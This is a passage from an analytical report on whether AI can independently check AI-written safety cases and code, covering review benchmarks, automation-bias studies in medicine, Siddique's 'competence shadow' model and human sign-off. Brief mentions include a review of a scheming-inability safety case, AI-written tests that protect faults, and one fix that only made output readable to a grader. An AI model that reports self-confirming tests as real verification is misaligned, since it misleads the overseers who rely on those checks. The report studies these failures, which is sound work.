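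Bloomfield also tried the tools. He had ChatGPT and Gemini list defeaters for a project report, then used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many defeaters there were altogether. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If the lists contain a and b defeaters and share m of them, the estimated total is

a × b / m

For example, two lists of 40 defeaters with 23 in common would give an estimate of about 70 in all. Bloomfield also estimated about 70, or about 30 if he counted only the most important. He calls his estimate speculative, and it is probably too low because the formula assumes that the lists are independent. Models with similar training tend to find the same things, which makes the overlap, m, too large.

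The two models missed the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they found the general class it belonged to. He thought a dialogue with them could improve an engineer's understanding, but warned that long, persuasive lists could displace the engineer's own thinking.

In another trial, Gemini translated 285 real assurance claims into simple logical statements, and 36 of them lost or changed their meaning. Translating the statements back into English exposed many of these errors. But the check can also confirm a mistake, which is circular assurance on a small scale. If the model misreads a heading about a threat assessment as a claim that the assessment is adequate, the translation back into English will contain the same false claim.

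Bloomfield suggests that engineers must justify using AI for now, but may one day have to justify not using it. That seems right, but the burden should shift only if there is evidence that AI does the job better. None of the studies above compared people and models by having them search the same documents for a known set of faults. Graydon and Lehman add that such a comparison should cover the whole process, including the people who supervise the AI, because supervision is a different task from analysis and nobody knows how well people do it.

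### No published test on a full-size file

Real assurance cases are far larger than the material in these tests. Yu and colleagues mention one for air traffic control that can exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. A brief search of 2026 research found no study that tests a current model on a complete file of this kind, although companies may have run such tests privately. The table shows what the closest studies used.

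| Study | Most recent models | Material | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1,000 separate driving scenarios | Agreement with experts |
| Ikhwantri and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 70 short cases for one product | Whether evidence cites a source |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o and others of its generation | One plant diagram | Similarity to an expert's worksheet; validity of scenarios |
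| Hildebrandt and Arigi | Claude Opus 4.1 | Two invented accidents | Experts' view of the analysis |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 | Four cases of at most 76 elements | Quality of the review's text |
| Rohlinger and colleagues | BERT, grading GPT-4's output | 172 separate defeaters | Agreement with experts |
| Marino and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 AI-written excerpts | Agreement with experts |

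The newest model in the table is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with the GPT-6 series. Today's best models would probably do better on most of these tasks, but finding out how much better would require rerunning the tests.

Results on short excerpts may also be a poor guide to performance on a full file, where the worst fault may be a conflict between a claim in the main argument and a figure in one of 400 supporting documents. A model might lose track of the figure, but it might also have its greatest advantage here, because it can read all 400 documents.

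Some researchers acknowledge this gap. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a tool that writes aviation hazard scenarios, and says that formal acceptance would still require validation on real certification programmes. Until then, the tool should supplement established methods, not replace them.

One likely reason for the lack of full-size tests is the amount of work human review takes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months reviewing one safety case from Google's AI laboratory. At that rate, a human baseline for ten cases would take more than three person-years.

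## How well does AI check code that AI wrote?

It is easier to measure how well AI reviews code than how well it reviews safety documents. Researchers can give a model a program with a known fault, count how often the model finds it, and usually confirm the fault by running the program. AI can check code in four ways, and a 2026 study covers each:

- Checking code against a requirement means deciding whether a program does what its written description asks for. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six lower-cost models 1,036 short Python and Java programs, 612 of them faulty.
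- Reading a change means looking for mistakes in an edit to existing software, ideally before developers merge it into the main version. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested this on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people found and fixed.
- Searching for security holes means looking for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 flaws from real changes to nine widely used programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL.
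- Writing tests means producing small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs that AI had written.

| Activity | Study | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against a requirement | Farrag | About 99% | 3.7% to 5.9% of correct programs rejected |
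| Reading a change | Yang, He and colleagues | 71.9% by the best model, in its top five comments | Not measured |
| Searching for security holes | Yang, Yang and colleagues | 32.5% to 78.1%, depending on the model | Not measured |
| Writing tests | Konstantinou and colleagues | 14% when the model had just written the faulty code, 25% when it worked from the task description alone | Not measured |

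Of the four studies, only the test-writing study was designed to use AI-written code. The code in the other three probably came mostly from people, so those studies measure how well AI reviews code in general.

### From short programs to real software

The 99% figure is impressive, but it comes from short, self-contained programs that each had a written requirement. If 10 of 100 such programs were faulty, the models would, on average, catch about 9.9 of them and wrongly reject about three of the 90 correct ones.

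Newer models appear to reject correct code less often than older ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models often rejected correct code, especially when asked to explain the fault and propose a fix. From their results, Farrag calculates that older models rejected 42% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 61% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. With the same programs and scoring, newer models rejected 15% and 20%.

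Many of those rejections were justified. Farrag found real defects in 79 of the disputed programs, all of which had already passed an audit as correct. The checking code released with one set of programs defined its tests but never ran them, so it passed all 533 supposedly correct entries and 252 faulty programs. From the outside, the result looked the same as if every program had passed a real test.

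Real code changes are harder to review than short programs. In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, which has since been superseded, scored highest at 71.9%. Opus 4.6 had scored 47.7% about five months earlier. The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. They also did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from one company's private code, where reviewers more often needed to know the rest of the project.

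This study also offers a rare comparison with people. The original human reviewers had caught half of the bugs. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs they had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so the people and the model together would have found 82.1%. Both missed the other 17.9%, compared with 14% if their misses had been unrelated. The earlier formula for joint misses gives a correlation of about 0.17, well below the correlations between AI models in most of the studies described above, although the tasks differ. This suggests that a person and a model may make a better pair of reviewers than two models, provided the person still does a full review.

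Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers did not check how many of its other comments were valid. Earlier results give some reason to doubt that they were. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that some combinations of tool and model made more than seven false reports per change. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that a score combining missed faults and false alarms fell from 0.847 out of 1 on artificial changes to 0.066 on real ones.

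### Right file, wrong diagnosis

In the security study, a model got credit only if it correctly explained what triggered the flaw and why the code was unsafe. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw.

For example, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program had freed. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but several said the program had failed to free the memory, which is nearly the opposite problem. A developer who acted on those reports could have made the code worse. A benchmark that counted any warning about the right file would have marked them correct.

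The eight models together still missed 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all eight missing even one flaw in common would have been only about 5%. Most of the 23 were logic errors, and the models also did worse when a flaw's causes were spread over several files.

A more thorough search can help. Anthropic's security-review tool raised Opus 5.5's catch rate by 7.7 percentage points and found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed. However, each of the six reports that caught one of these flaws listed more than a dozen findings, so someone would have had to sort through the other findings too.

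### How a wrong timeout passes every test

A test is a useful check only if its expected result is right. A model that misreads a requirement when writing the code may repeat the mistake when writing the tests.

Suppose the brake controller must fall back to ordinary braking if a wheel sensor sends no reading for 10 milliseconds (ms). The mistake could spread as follows:

1. The model takes the limit to be 100 ms and writes code that falls back only after 100 ms without a reading.
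2. Someone asks the same model for tests. It writes one in which the sensor is silent for 50 ms and the controller should carry on as normal, and another in which the sensor is silent for 150 ms and the controller should fall back.
3. Both tests pass, because the code and the tests use the same wrong limit.
4. The two tests between them run every line of this code and both outcomes of its decision, so the coverage report shows 100%.
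5. The traceability matrix links the requirement to the code and to two passing tests.

The controller now relies on an old reading for up to 90 ms longer than the requirement allows. At 108 km/h, a car travels 2.7 metres in that time. More careful tests at 99 ms and 101 ms would also pass. A test with 11 ms of silence would expose the mistake, but only someone who had read the requirement correctly would write that test.

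Test coverage measures which code ran, not whether the tests expected the right results. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the models' tests covered about 95% to 99% of the lines whether or not the models had seen the faulty code. But tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with 14% when the model had just written the faulty code. Giving a model the description along with the code hardly helped, and neither did asking it to reason step by step.

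The 25% is low partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to expose. The models were fairly small, so the best current models may write better tests. Still, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that working from a written specification helped but did not make the tests reliable.

The 50 ms test in the example misses the fault and also protects it. If an engineer later corrects the limit to 10 ms, the test will fail, and the correction will appear to have broken the controller. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often AI-written tests protect a fault in this way. They planted faults in 145 real changes to three scientific and data-analysis projects, then had a model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests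 passed only while the fault was there, and 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. After several later changes to the software, 83% to 91% of the tests that protected a fault still did so.

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) found that expected test results written by five older models agreed more closely with the requirement than with the software being tested, although the study covered only ten bugs. Giving the test writer the requirement and hiding the code is therefore an easy improvement. It doesn't help if the requirement is wrong, and *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a person.

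An AI reviewer would also have a good chance of catching the timeout by comparing the code with the requirement. Conventional code scanners would probably miss it because they look for unsafe patterns and would treat 100 the same as 10. As *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) points out, they do not establish whether the software does what its specification asks.

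### Reviewing its own code or another model's

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's without running the code, and wrote a final version.

| Author | Correct without review | After its own review | After the other model's review |
|---|---|---|---|
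| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own code a great deal when reviewing it, and Claude improved GPT-5.5's code slightly more. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's code, it fixed three wrong solutions and broke 13 correct ones. Review by the other company's model beat self-review only when that model was also the stronger programmer. This fits the earlier doubts about whether changing vendor helps in itself.

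The experiment measures repair as well as review, because the reviewer always had to submit a final program. The reviewer could therefore break working code, which an assessor who only reports faults cannot do. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the scoring system from reading the solution.

Starting a new conversation for the review seems to make little difference. In Song's study of planted errors, a score that combines errors found and false reports was 27.1% when Claude reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6% when it did so in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Two separate Claude reviews overlapped in 52% of their correct findings, compared with 37% to 46% for Claude and an outside model. The outside models therefore found some different errors, but much of what they found was the same.

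Neither experiment had a person review the same AI-written code. The comparison between people and Opus 5 on real code changes is the nearest substitute, but much of that code was written before modern AI.

### Flaws that people had missed

The strongest case for AI checking comes from PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) explains that attackers could have used the weakness to reach data and take control of websites. OpenAI says AI found it before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026).

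PHP is also among the most exposed software, so many skilled people had reason to look for such flaws. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that one bug was two years old and had stumped human developers. Researchers working with AI used it to build working attacks in two weeks. If developers already knew about the bug, the AI's main contribution may have been to show how dangerous it was, which is still very valuable.

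A working attack also proves that the flaw is real, so nobody has to trust the opinion of the model or of a second model. This makes the PHP result much stronger evidence than a favourable AI review of the same code would have been.

The benchmarks suggest that PHP was not a lucky exception. The security study covers 265 flaws that were reported only after developers had merged the changes that caused them. The best model, Grok 4.6, found 207. This shows that AI can find many serious flaws that the usual process misses, and a company that declines to use it for this is probably leaving some of them in its products. It does not show that AI reviews code better than people do, because the study leaves out flaws that people caught before merging.

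### What a successful search says about the remaining faults

A certificate concerns the faults that remain. The PHP audits removed two critical flaws, which made the language safer, but they do not show how many flaws are left. An audit that finds eight faults leaves about two if it catches 80% of all faults and about twelve if it catches 40%, but the report would look the same in both cases.

A clean report makes a serious fault less likely but does not rule one out. Suppose 10 out of 100 pieces of software contain a serious fault, and a reviewer catches 64% of these faults and raises no false alarms. On average, it flags 6.4 pieces and passes the other 93.6, of which 3.6 are faulty. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 4%. With a 99% catch rate, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

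Both results depend on the starting figure of 10%, which would be hard to establish for a new product. They also assume that the benchmark's catch rate applies to this product's faults. Most of the benchmark bugs come from bug reports and security records, so the benchmark omits faults that nobody has found, which may well be harder for AI to find too. Even a machine-checked proof can only rule out violations of a stated property, so it would not help if that property were a 100 ms timeout.

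### Certified embedded software

There is less evidence for embedded systems, which are computers built into machines, such as brake controllers, even though AI already seems to be commonly used to write their code. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* cites a survey of 785 developers in which 89% of embedded development teams used AI coding assistants. A quarter of organisations banned these assistants, but developers in most of those organisations said they used them anyway. Jama has an interest in the problem because it sells software for managing requirements, and a team that uses an assistant may not put its code in a certified product. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, says that concerns about accuracy still limit the use of AI in safety-critical work.

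None of the four studies in the opening table tested certified embedded software. The closest evidence concerns Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Farrag describes a study in which twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty designs. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. A certification team could tolerate a few false alarms, but a reviewer that rejects more than half of the correct designs would be of little use.

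Embedded code also raises problems that ordinary benchmarks rarely cover. For example, a model may choose a timeout that the requirement doesn't mention. Jama points out that DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, treats such a choice as a "derived requirement", which the developers must write down and pass to the people assessing safety. The model may instead put 100 ms in the code without reporting it, and a reviewer checking the code against the requirement would then have nothing to compare that value with.

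The code can even contain the right number and still be wrong. Suppose the requirement is a 10 ms timeout and the code waits for a count of 10, but the controller's timer counts once every 10 ms, so the real timeout is 100 ms. An AI reviewer that sees only the requirement and the code would find a 10 in both, and a test on an office computer with a simulated 1 ms timer would pass. An engineer who unplugs the sensor on the real controller and measures the delay would find the mistake.

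## Does a human signature restore the independent check?

Human sign-off is a named person's formal approval of a document or code, however much or little checking came before it. The NRC says that its AI tool will always have a human in the loop, and the proposal for agent-to-agent licensing would have a person sign anything legally binding. The study of real code changes gives some reason to value a human reviewer, because people and Claude Opus 5 missed fairly different bugs. But those people reviewed the code without seeing the model's comments, whereas a signatory often starts from a finished AI draft, which can change what they look for.

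### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output and search less for what it missed. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute it to limited attention. People skip their own check when a machine has already offered an answer, particularly when they have a lot to think about. Conscientious people can therefore show the bias too.

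An experiment with breast X-rays suggests that the effect can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but were actually simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

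A product that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases would be a poor one, so these figures show how people respond to bad advice, not how much harm a good tool does. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a much better tool, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 32 readings, pathologists were less accurate after seeing the tool's advice, and in 12 of these they had clearly adopted a wrong suggestion. Those 12 readings are 0.2% of the total, but about a tenth of those in which the tool was wrong.

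*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result from experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed AI advice that contradicted their first judgment about whether the share was above or below 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Time pressure made the estimates worse but did not make such reversals more frequent.

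People also tend to defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for safety files. Anyone can look up a citation, but an engineer needs a long time to confirm that a hazard analysis of a brake controller is complete. An AI tool's good track record may add to the problem. FDA staff who have seen Elsa invent studies have a reason to stay alert, but a reviewer who has approved 200 sound drafts in a row has much less reason to search the next one for errors.

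A reviewer's confidence also doesn't show whether the tool has misled them. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes an autism diagnosis experiment in which clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident when they used the AI, but their confidence did not vary with its accuracy.

### What professionals do with language models

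The best-known warning comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. AI assistance lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the model's abilities, as *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) recounts, and improved it on other tasks. The experiment used an early model, and newer ones can probably do many of the tasks that it could not. But people may still have trouble telling which tasks a model cannot do, as they did in the experiment.

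Later studies of doctors show two opposite problems. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The doctors who had the model apparently ignored or failed to draw out much of the help it could have provided.

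In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the assistance worked much better on average. The 46 participants, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

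Physicians abandoned correct answers more often when a cited source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers with plausible sources may have concerned harder questions. Still, AI-written safety documents are full of citations, and a real document that seems to support a false claim could persuade a signatory in the same way.

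Some evidence from ordinary practice is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of a patient with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

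### The competence shadow

Siddique, an independent researcher in Canada, has tried to turn these findings into a mathematical model of safety analysis. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking after they see an AI's analysis. An engineer who reads a list of mechanical brake failures may correct several of them but never consider electrical interference.

The model defines quality as the share of all safety-critical issues that the final analysis identifies. If a system has 100 such issues and the analysis lists 85, its quality is 0.85. Four mechanisms reduce what a reviewer can add to an AI draft, and each has a multiplier:

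- **Scope framing.** The AI's categories define what counts as a relevant failure, so others are harder to think of. Siddique assumes that 80% of the possible failures remain within reach, a multiplier of 0.8.
- **Attention allocation.** Checking the items on a list is a bounded task with visible progress, while searching for missing ones is open-ended. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, and uses a multiplier of 0.3 for what is left.
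- **Confidence asymmetry.** Engineers doubt a hazard that they found and the AI did not. The model assumes that they keep 70% of such findings, or 0.7.
- **Time compression.** Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule. A cut from 40 hours to 24 gives a multiplier of 0.6.

Multiplying the first three factors gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, and the time cut reduces this to about 0.1. A reviewer therefore keeps about a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed.

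The number of these mechanisms that apply depends on how people and AI divide the work. The table gives the model's formula for each of four arrangements. In these formulas, h is the share of issues that a person finds when working alone (0.85 in Siddique's example), a is the share that the AI finds when working alone (0.65), k is the number of people, s is 0.168 and t is the time multiplier (0.6).

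| Arrangement | How it works | Expected quality | Siddique's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft first | The AI writes an analysis and people review it | a + (1 − a)[1 − (1 − s·t·h)ᵏ] | 0.68 with one reviewer |
| Separate analyses | People and AI work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst combines them | 1 − r·b − (1 − r)(1 − h)ᵏ(1 − a) | 0.88 with three people |
| AI for clerical work | People do all the safety reasoning, and the AI formats and cross-references it | h(1 − e·d) | 0.84 |
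| Person first | A person completes an analysis, then asks the AI for gaps | h + (1 − h)·c·(1 − g)·a | 0.90 |

For separate analyses, r (0.3) is the correlation between the analysts and b (0.4) is the probability of a shared blind spot. For clerical work, e (0.03) is the chance that the AI's part includes some safety reasoning, and d (0.5) is the share of issues this would affect. When a person goes first, c (0.7) is the share of the AI's new findings that the person accepts, and g (0.3) is how far the person's list narrows the AI's search.

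### The same person and the same AI, in a different order

Suppose the brake controller has 100 safety-critical issues. In the first arrangement, the AI's draft lists 65 of them. The reviewer would normally find 85% of the other 35, but the four reductions lower that to 8.6% (0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85). That adds three issues, for a total of 68. The engineer would have found 85 without the AI.

If the engineer works first, they find 85 issues and miss 15. The AI alone could find 65% of those 15, but the engineer's list narrows its search by 30% and the engineer accepts only 70% of what it finds. The AI therefore adds 15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about five, for a total of 90.

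Siddique's 22-issue advantage for having the engineer go first assumes that only the engineer who reviews a draft loses time. If the engineer who goes first also loses 40% of their time, they find 51 issues instead of 85. The AI then adds about 16, for a total of 67, slightly worse than reviewing a draft. With full time in both arrangements, the totals are 90 for going first and 70 for reviewing a draft. So in this model, going first helps only if the engineer gets enough time to do the analysis properly.

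### How far to trust the model

Siddique says that nobody has measured these parameters in safety engineering. The estimate of 60% to 70% of effort for checking is a guess informed by earlier research on automation bias, and the model is most sensitive to guesses like this one.

The model also treats every hour as equally productive, so it predicts that an engineer who spends 30% of the usual effort on searching will find 30% as many hazards. The first hours of a search probably turn up the obvious hazards quickly, so an engineer who skips the last hours would miss fewer hazards than the model predicts, though the missed ones might well be the subtle ones.

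Two of the published results need correcting. With the example's own figures, Siddique's formula for when an AI draft does no harm gives a threshold of 0.84, not the 0.74 in the paper. An AI that finds 80% of issues would wrongly pass the printed threshold. The result for separate analyses also depends on having three people. With one person, the formula gives 0.84 for the combined list, which is impossible because that list includes everything the person found, and the person alone finds 0.85.

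The consultants' experiment mainly shows that the choice of task matters, because by Siddique's description the harm occurred on tasks that were beyond the model. The paper cites the experiment as direct evidence that the way people and AI work together determines whether the AI helps, but the experiment gives that claim less support than Siddique suggests.

A randomised trial of doctors comes closer to testing the order of work. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases. One group could consult a customised GPT-4 from the start, and the other wrote down its own answers before seeing the AI's. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors scored 75% before they saw the AI. On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher,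 by 8.9 points.

The trial's result is consistent with the competence shadow. Siddique's model predicts harm only when the AI is clearly worse than the person, and the AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, well above the doctors. With a doctor at 0.75 and an AI at 0.87, Siddique's formulas give about 0.88 when the AI drafts first and 0.86 when the person does. The trial found a difference in the same direction, although scores for diagnostic reasoning are not shares of hazards found. The trial does not settle the case that worries Siddique, in which a competent engineer reviews a draft by a weaker AI. The hazard analysis studies described earlier suggest that this was still the usual case with the models tested, but that may change.

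Everett and colleagues also found that the AI was less independent when it saw the doctor's answers first. They had told it to analyse each case before considering those answers. Even so, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A company that wants an independent opinion from an AI should therefore withhold the engineer's analysis until the AI has finished its own.

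Answering before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect a person's judgment either. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all did so, but they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Siddique's formula assumes that people keep everything they found on their own. This is more realistic for a list of hazards, where an engineer can add the AI's suggestions, than for a safety rating, where the engineer has to choose one level.

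### An experiment that could measure the shadow

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers carry out hazard analyses under each arrangement. Such a study could use a system whose hazards are well known from tests and past incidents, such as an older brake controller. The researchers would prepare an AI draft that omits some of those hazards, then randomly assign engineers to work alone, review the draft, or analyse the system before reviewing the draft. Half of each group would get the full time and half would get 60% of it.

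The researchers could then measure each multiplier separately. Screen recordings would show how much time reviewers spend checking listed hazards and how much they spend searching for others. Comparing reviewers' notes with those of engineers working alone would show whether the draft had made whole categories of hazard harder to think of. To measure lost confidence, the researchers could count the hazards that reviewers noted but left out of the final analysis. The groups with less time would show the effect of a shorter schedule.

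Nobody can list every hazard of a real system, so the results would cover only the known ones. The experiment would also need many qualified engineers for several days each. But companies would learn more from even a small version that compared reviewing a draft with working alone than they do from the current estimates.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Automation bias affects people while they have the AI's advice in front of them. Reviewers who always start from an AI draft may also become worse at finding problems without one. The physician trials described here cannot show whether this happens because they tested people in single sessions, and the skill would presumably take months to fade.

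*Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes the risk for trainee doctors, who need practice in thinking of possible diagnoses and revising them as new information arrives. It notes that the warnings come largely from opinion pieces and surveys. The same mechanism could plausibly affect safety engineers, since hazard analysis is mainly thinking of what could go wrong. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

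The mammography experiment offers some indirect evidence. Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. If experience gives that protection, junior engineers who only edit AI drafts may never acquire it, and a company might not notice until its senior staff retire. However, trainees might learn faster with a good AI to show them what they missed.

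To test whether editing AI drafts weakens people's ability to find hazards, a company could have one group of trainees write hazard analyses by hand for six months and another group edit AI drafts, then give both groups a new system to analyse without AI. For established reviewers, researchers could compare offices that adopt the tools at different times, testing staff without AI before and after adoption. In either study, researchers would need to count the hazards people find, because a well-edited document would not reveal a loss of skill.

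### The survey on unchecked AI and fines

*Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, November 2026) reports that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. The finding probably comes from a survey by Enhesa, a firm that tracks changes in regulation. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, October 2026) describes that survey, which covered sustainability, compliance, safety and legal staff at multinational companies and found that 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review.

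The 40% is worrying in itself. The link with fines is much harder to interpret, because companies that skip checks probably differ from the others in many ways. Suppose 20 of 100 well-run companies skip checks, as do 80 of 100 badly run ones, and regulators fine 5% of the well-run companies and 40% of the badly run ones, whether or not they check AI output. Among the 100 companies that skip checks, 1 well-run and 32 badly run companies are fined, or 33%. Among the 100 that check, 4 well-run and 8 badly run companies are fined, or 12%. Companies that skip checks are therefore 2.75 times as likely to be fined, even though checking has no effect in this example.

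A separate EY report makes this kind of explanation more plausible. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster. A company that does this is probably cutting corners elsewhere. Some fines may also be for breaches that happened before the company used AI.

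None of this means skipping checks is harmless, and skipping them can itself be a violation, as it was for Purolea. To estimate how much expert review reduces errors, a company could randomly select some AI outputs for review before use, then have an outside expert count the errors that remain in the reviewed and unreviewed outputs. Errors would be a better measure than fines, which are rare and often arrive years later.

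### What a named signatory can add

The best reply is that a signature changes the incentives. If engineers could lose their licence or their job over a bad approval, they have a reason to refuse to sign until they have read the file. If the product cannot ship without that signature, the refusal also costs the company money, so its managers have a reason to pay for the extra hours. Liability can therefore lead to real checking that an anonymous review would not get. The physicians in the trials had much less at stake. Everett and colleagues, for example, paid participants a fixed fee of $100 or $199 for an hour, so they lost nothing by accepting bad advice.

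This works only if the signatory has enough time. At two minutes a page, reading a 500-page safety case once takes almost 17 hours. A signatory with four hours can read 120 pages. Liability may make them choose those pages more carefully, but it doesn't give them time to read the other 380. Careful work with AI can also take longer than work without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but needed more time. Lack of time also limits anyone who has to approve large amounts of AI-written code.

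The signatory also needs the authority to stop a release. If the company can ask someone more willing to sign, the threat of a refusal gives the signatory little influence, and liability mostly determines whom to blame. A signature doesn't prove that the signatory checked the evidence, either. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it.

Liability also depends on somebody discovering the error. Under the Gujarat reforms, someone might repeat an auditor's reading within weeks. If an engineer approves a brake controller whose hazard analysis omits a hazard, nobody may notice for ten years, and by then the engineer may have moved to another company.

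Ascher argues that US agencies using AI to draft regulations should produce no more AI text than people can review, and should avoid using AI where checking its answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would find it much harder to confirm that it is consistent with all of them. Similarly, a signatory to a safety case can easily check whether a test report supports a particular claim. To know whether the AI has left out a hazard, they would have to redo much of the hazard analysis, preferably before reading the draft.

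In EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*, Rick Tobin, who runs a company that sells safety training, gives an invented example of what a signature can miss. A factory asks an AI for a procedure to isolate a machine from its power before workers clear a jam. The safety manager tidies the formatting, adds the company logo and issues the procedure. It does not mention the air pressure stored in the machine, and a worker is seriously injured. Tobin argues that the employer is responsible, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

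He recommends that a competent person compare such a procedure with the law, the manufacturer's instructions and the actual machine, and record which sources they checked. That record matters to the assessor who comes next in the audit chain. As Siddique points out, an assessor cannot tell from two identical hazard tables that an engineer reasoned through one and only edited the other. If the engineer recorded the hours spent, the sources used and the hazards added or rejected, the assessor could at least ask about them.

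## What keeps a check independent when both sides use AI?

If AI helps both to write the evidence and to check it, the audit chain needs some steps that work even if every model involved is wrong. Such steps can keep the check independent in its errors, its information and its interests. Formal proof is the strictest of these steps, but it has the narrowest scope.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

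A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof in which a small, fixed program verifies every step without using a language model. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, this program is called the kernel. It contains a short list of logical rules, such as the rule that B follows once the proof has established both A and "A implies B". The kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

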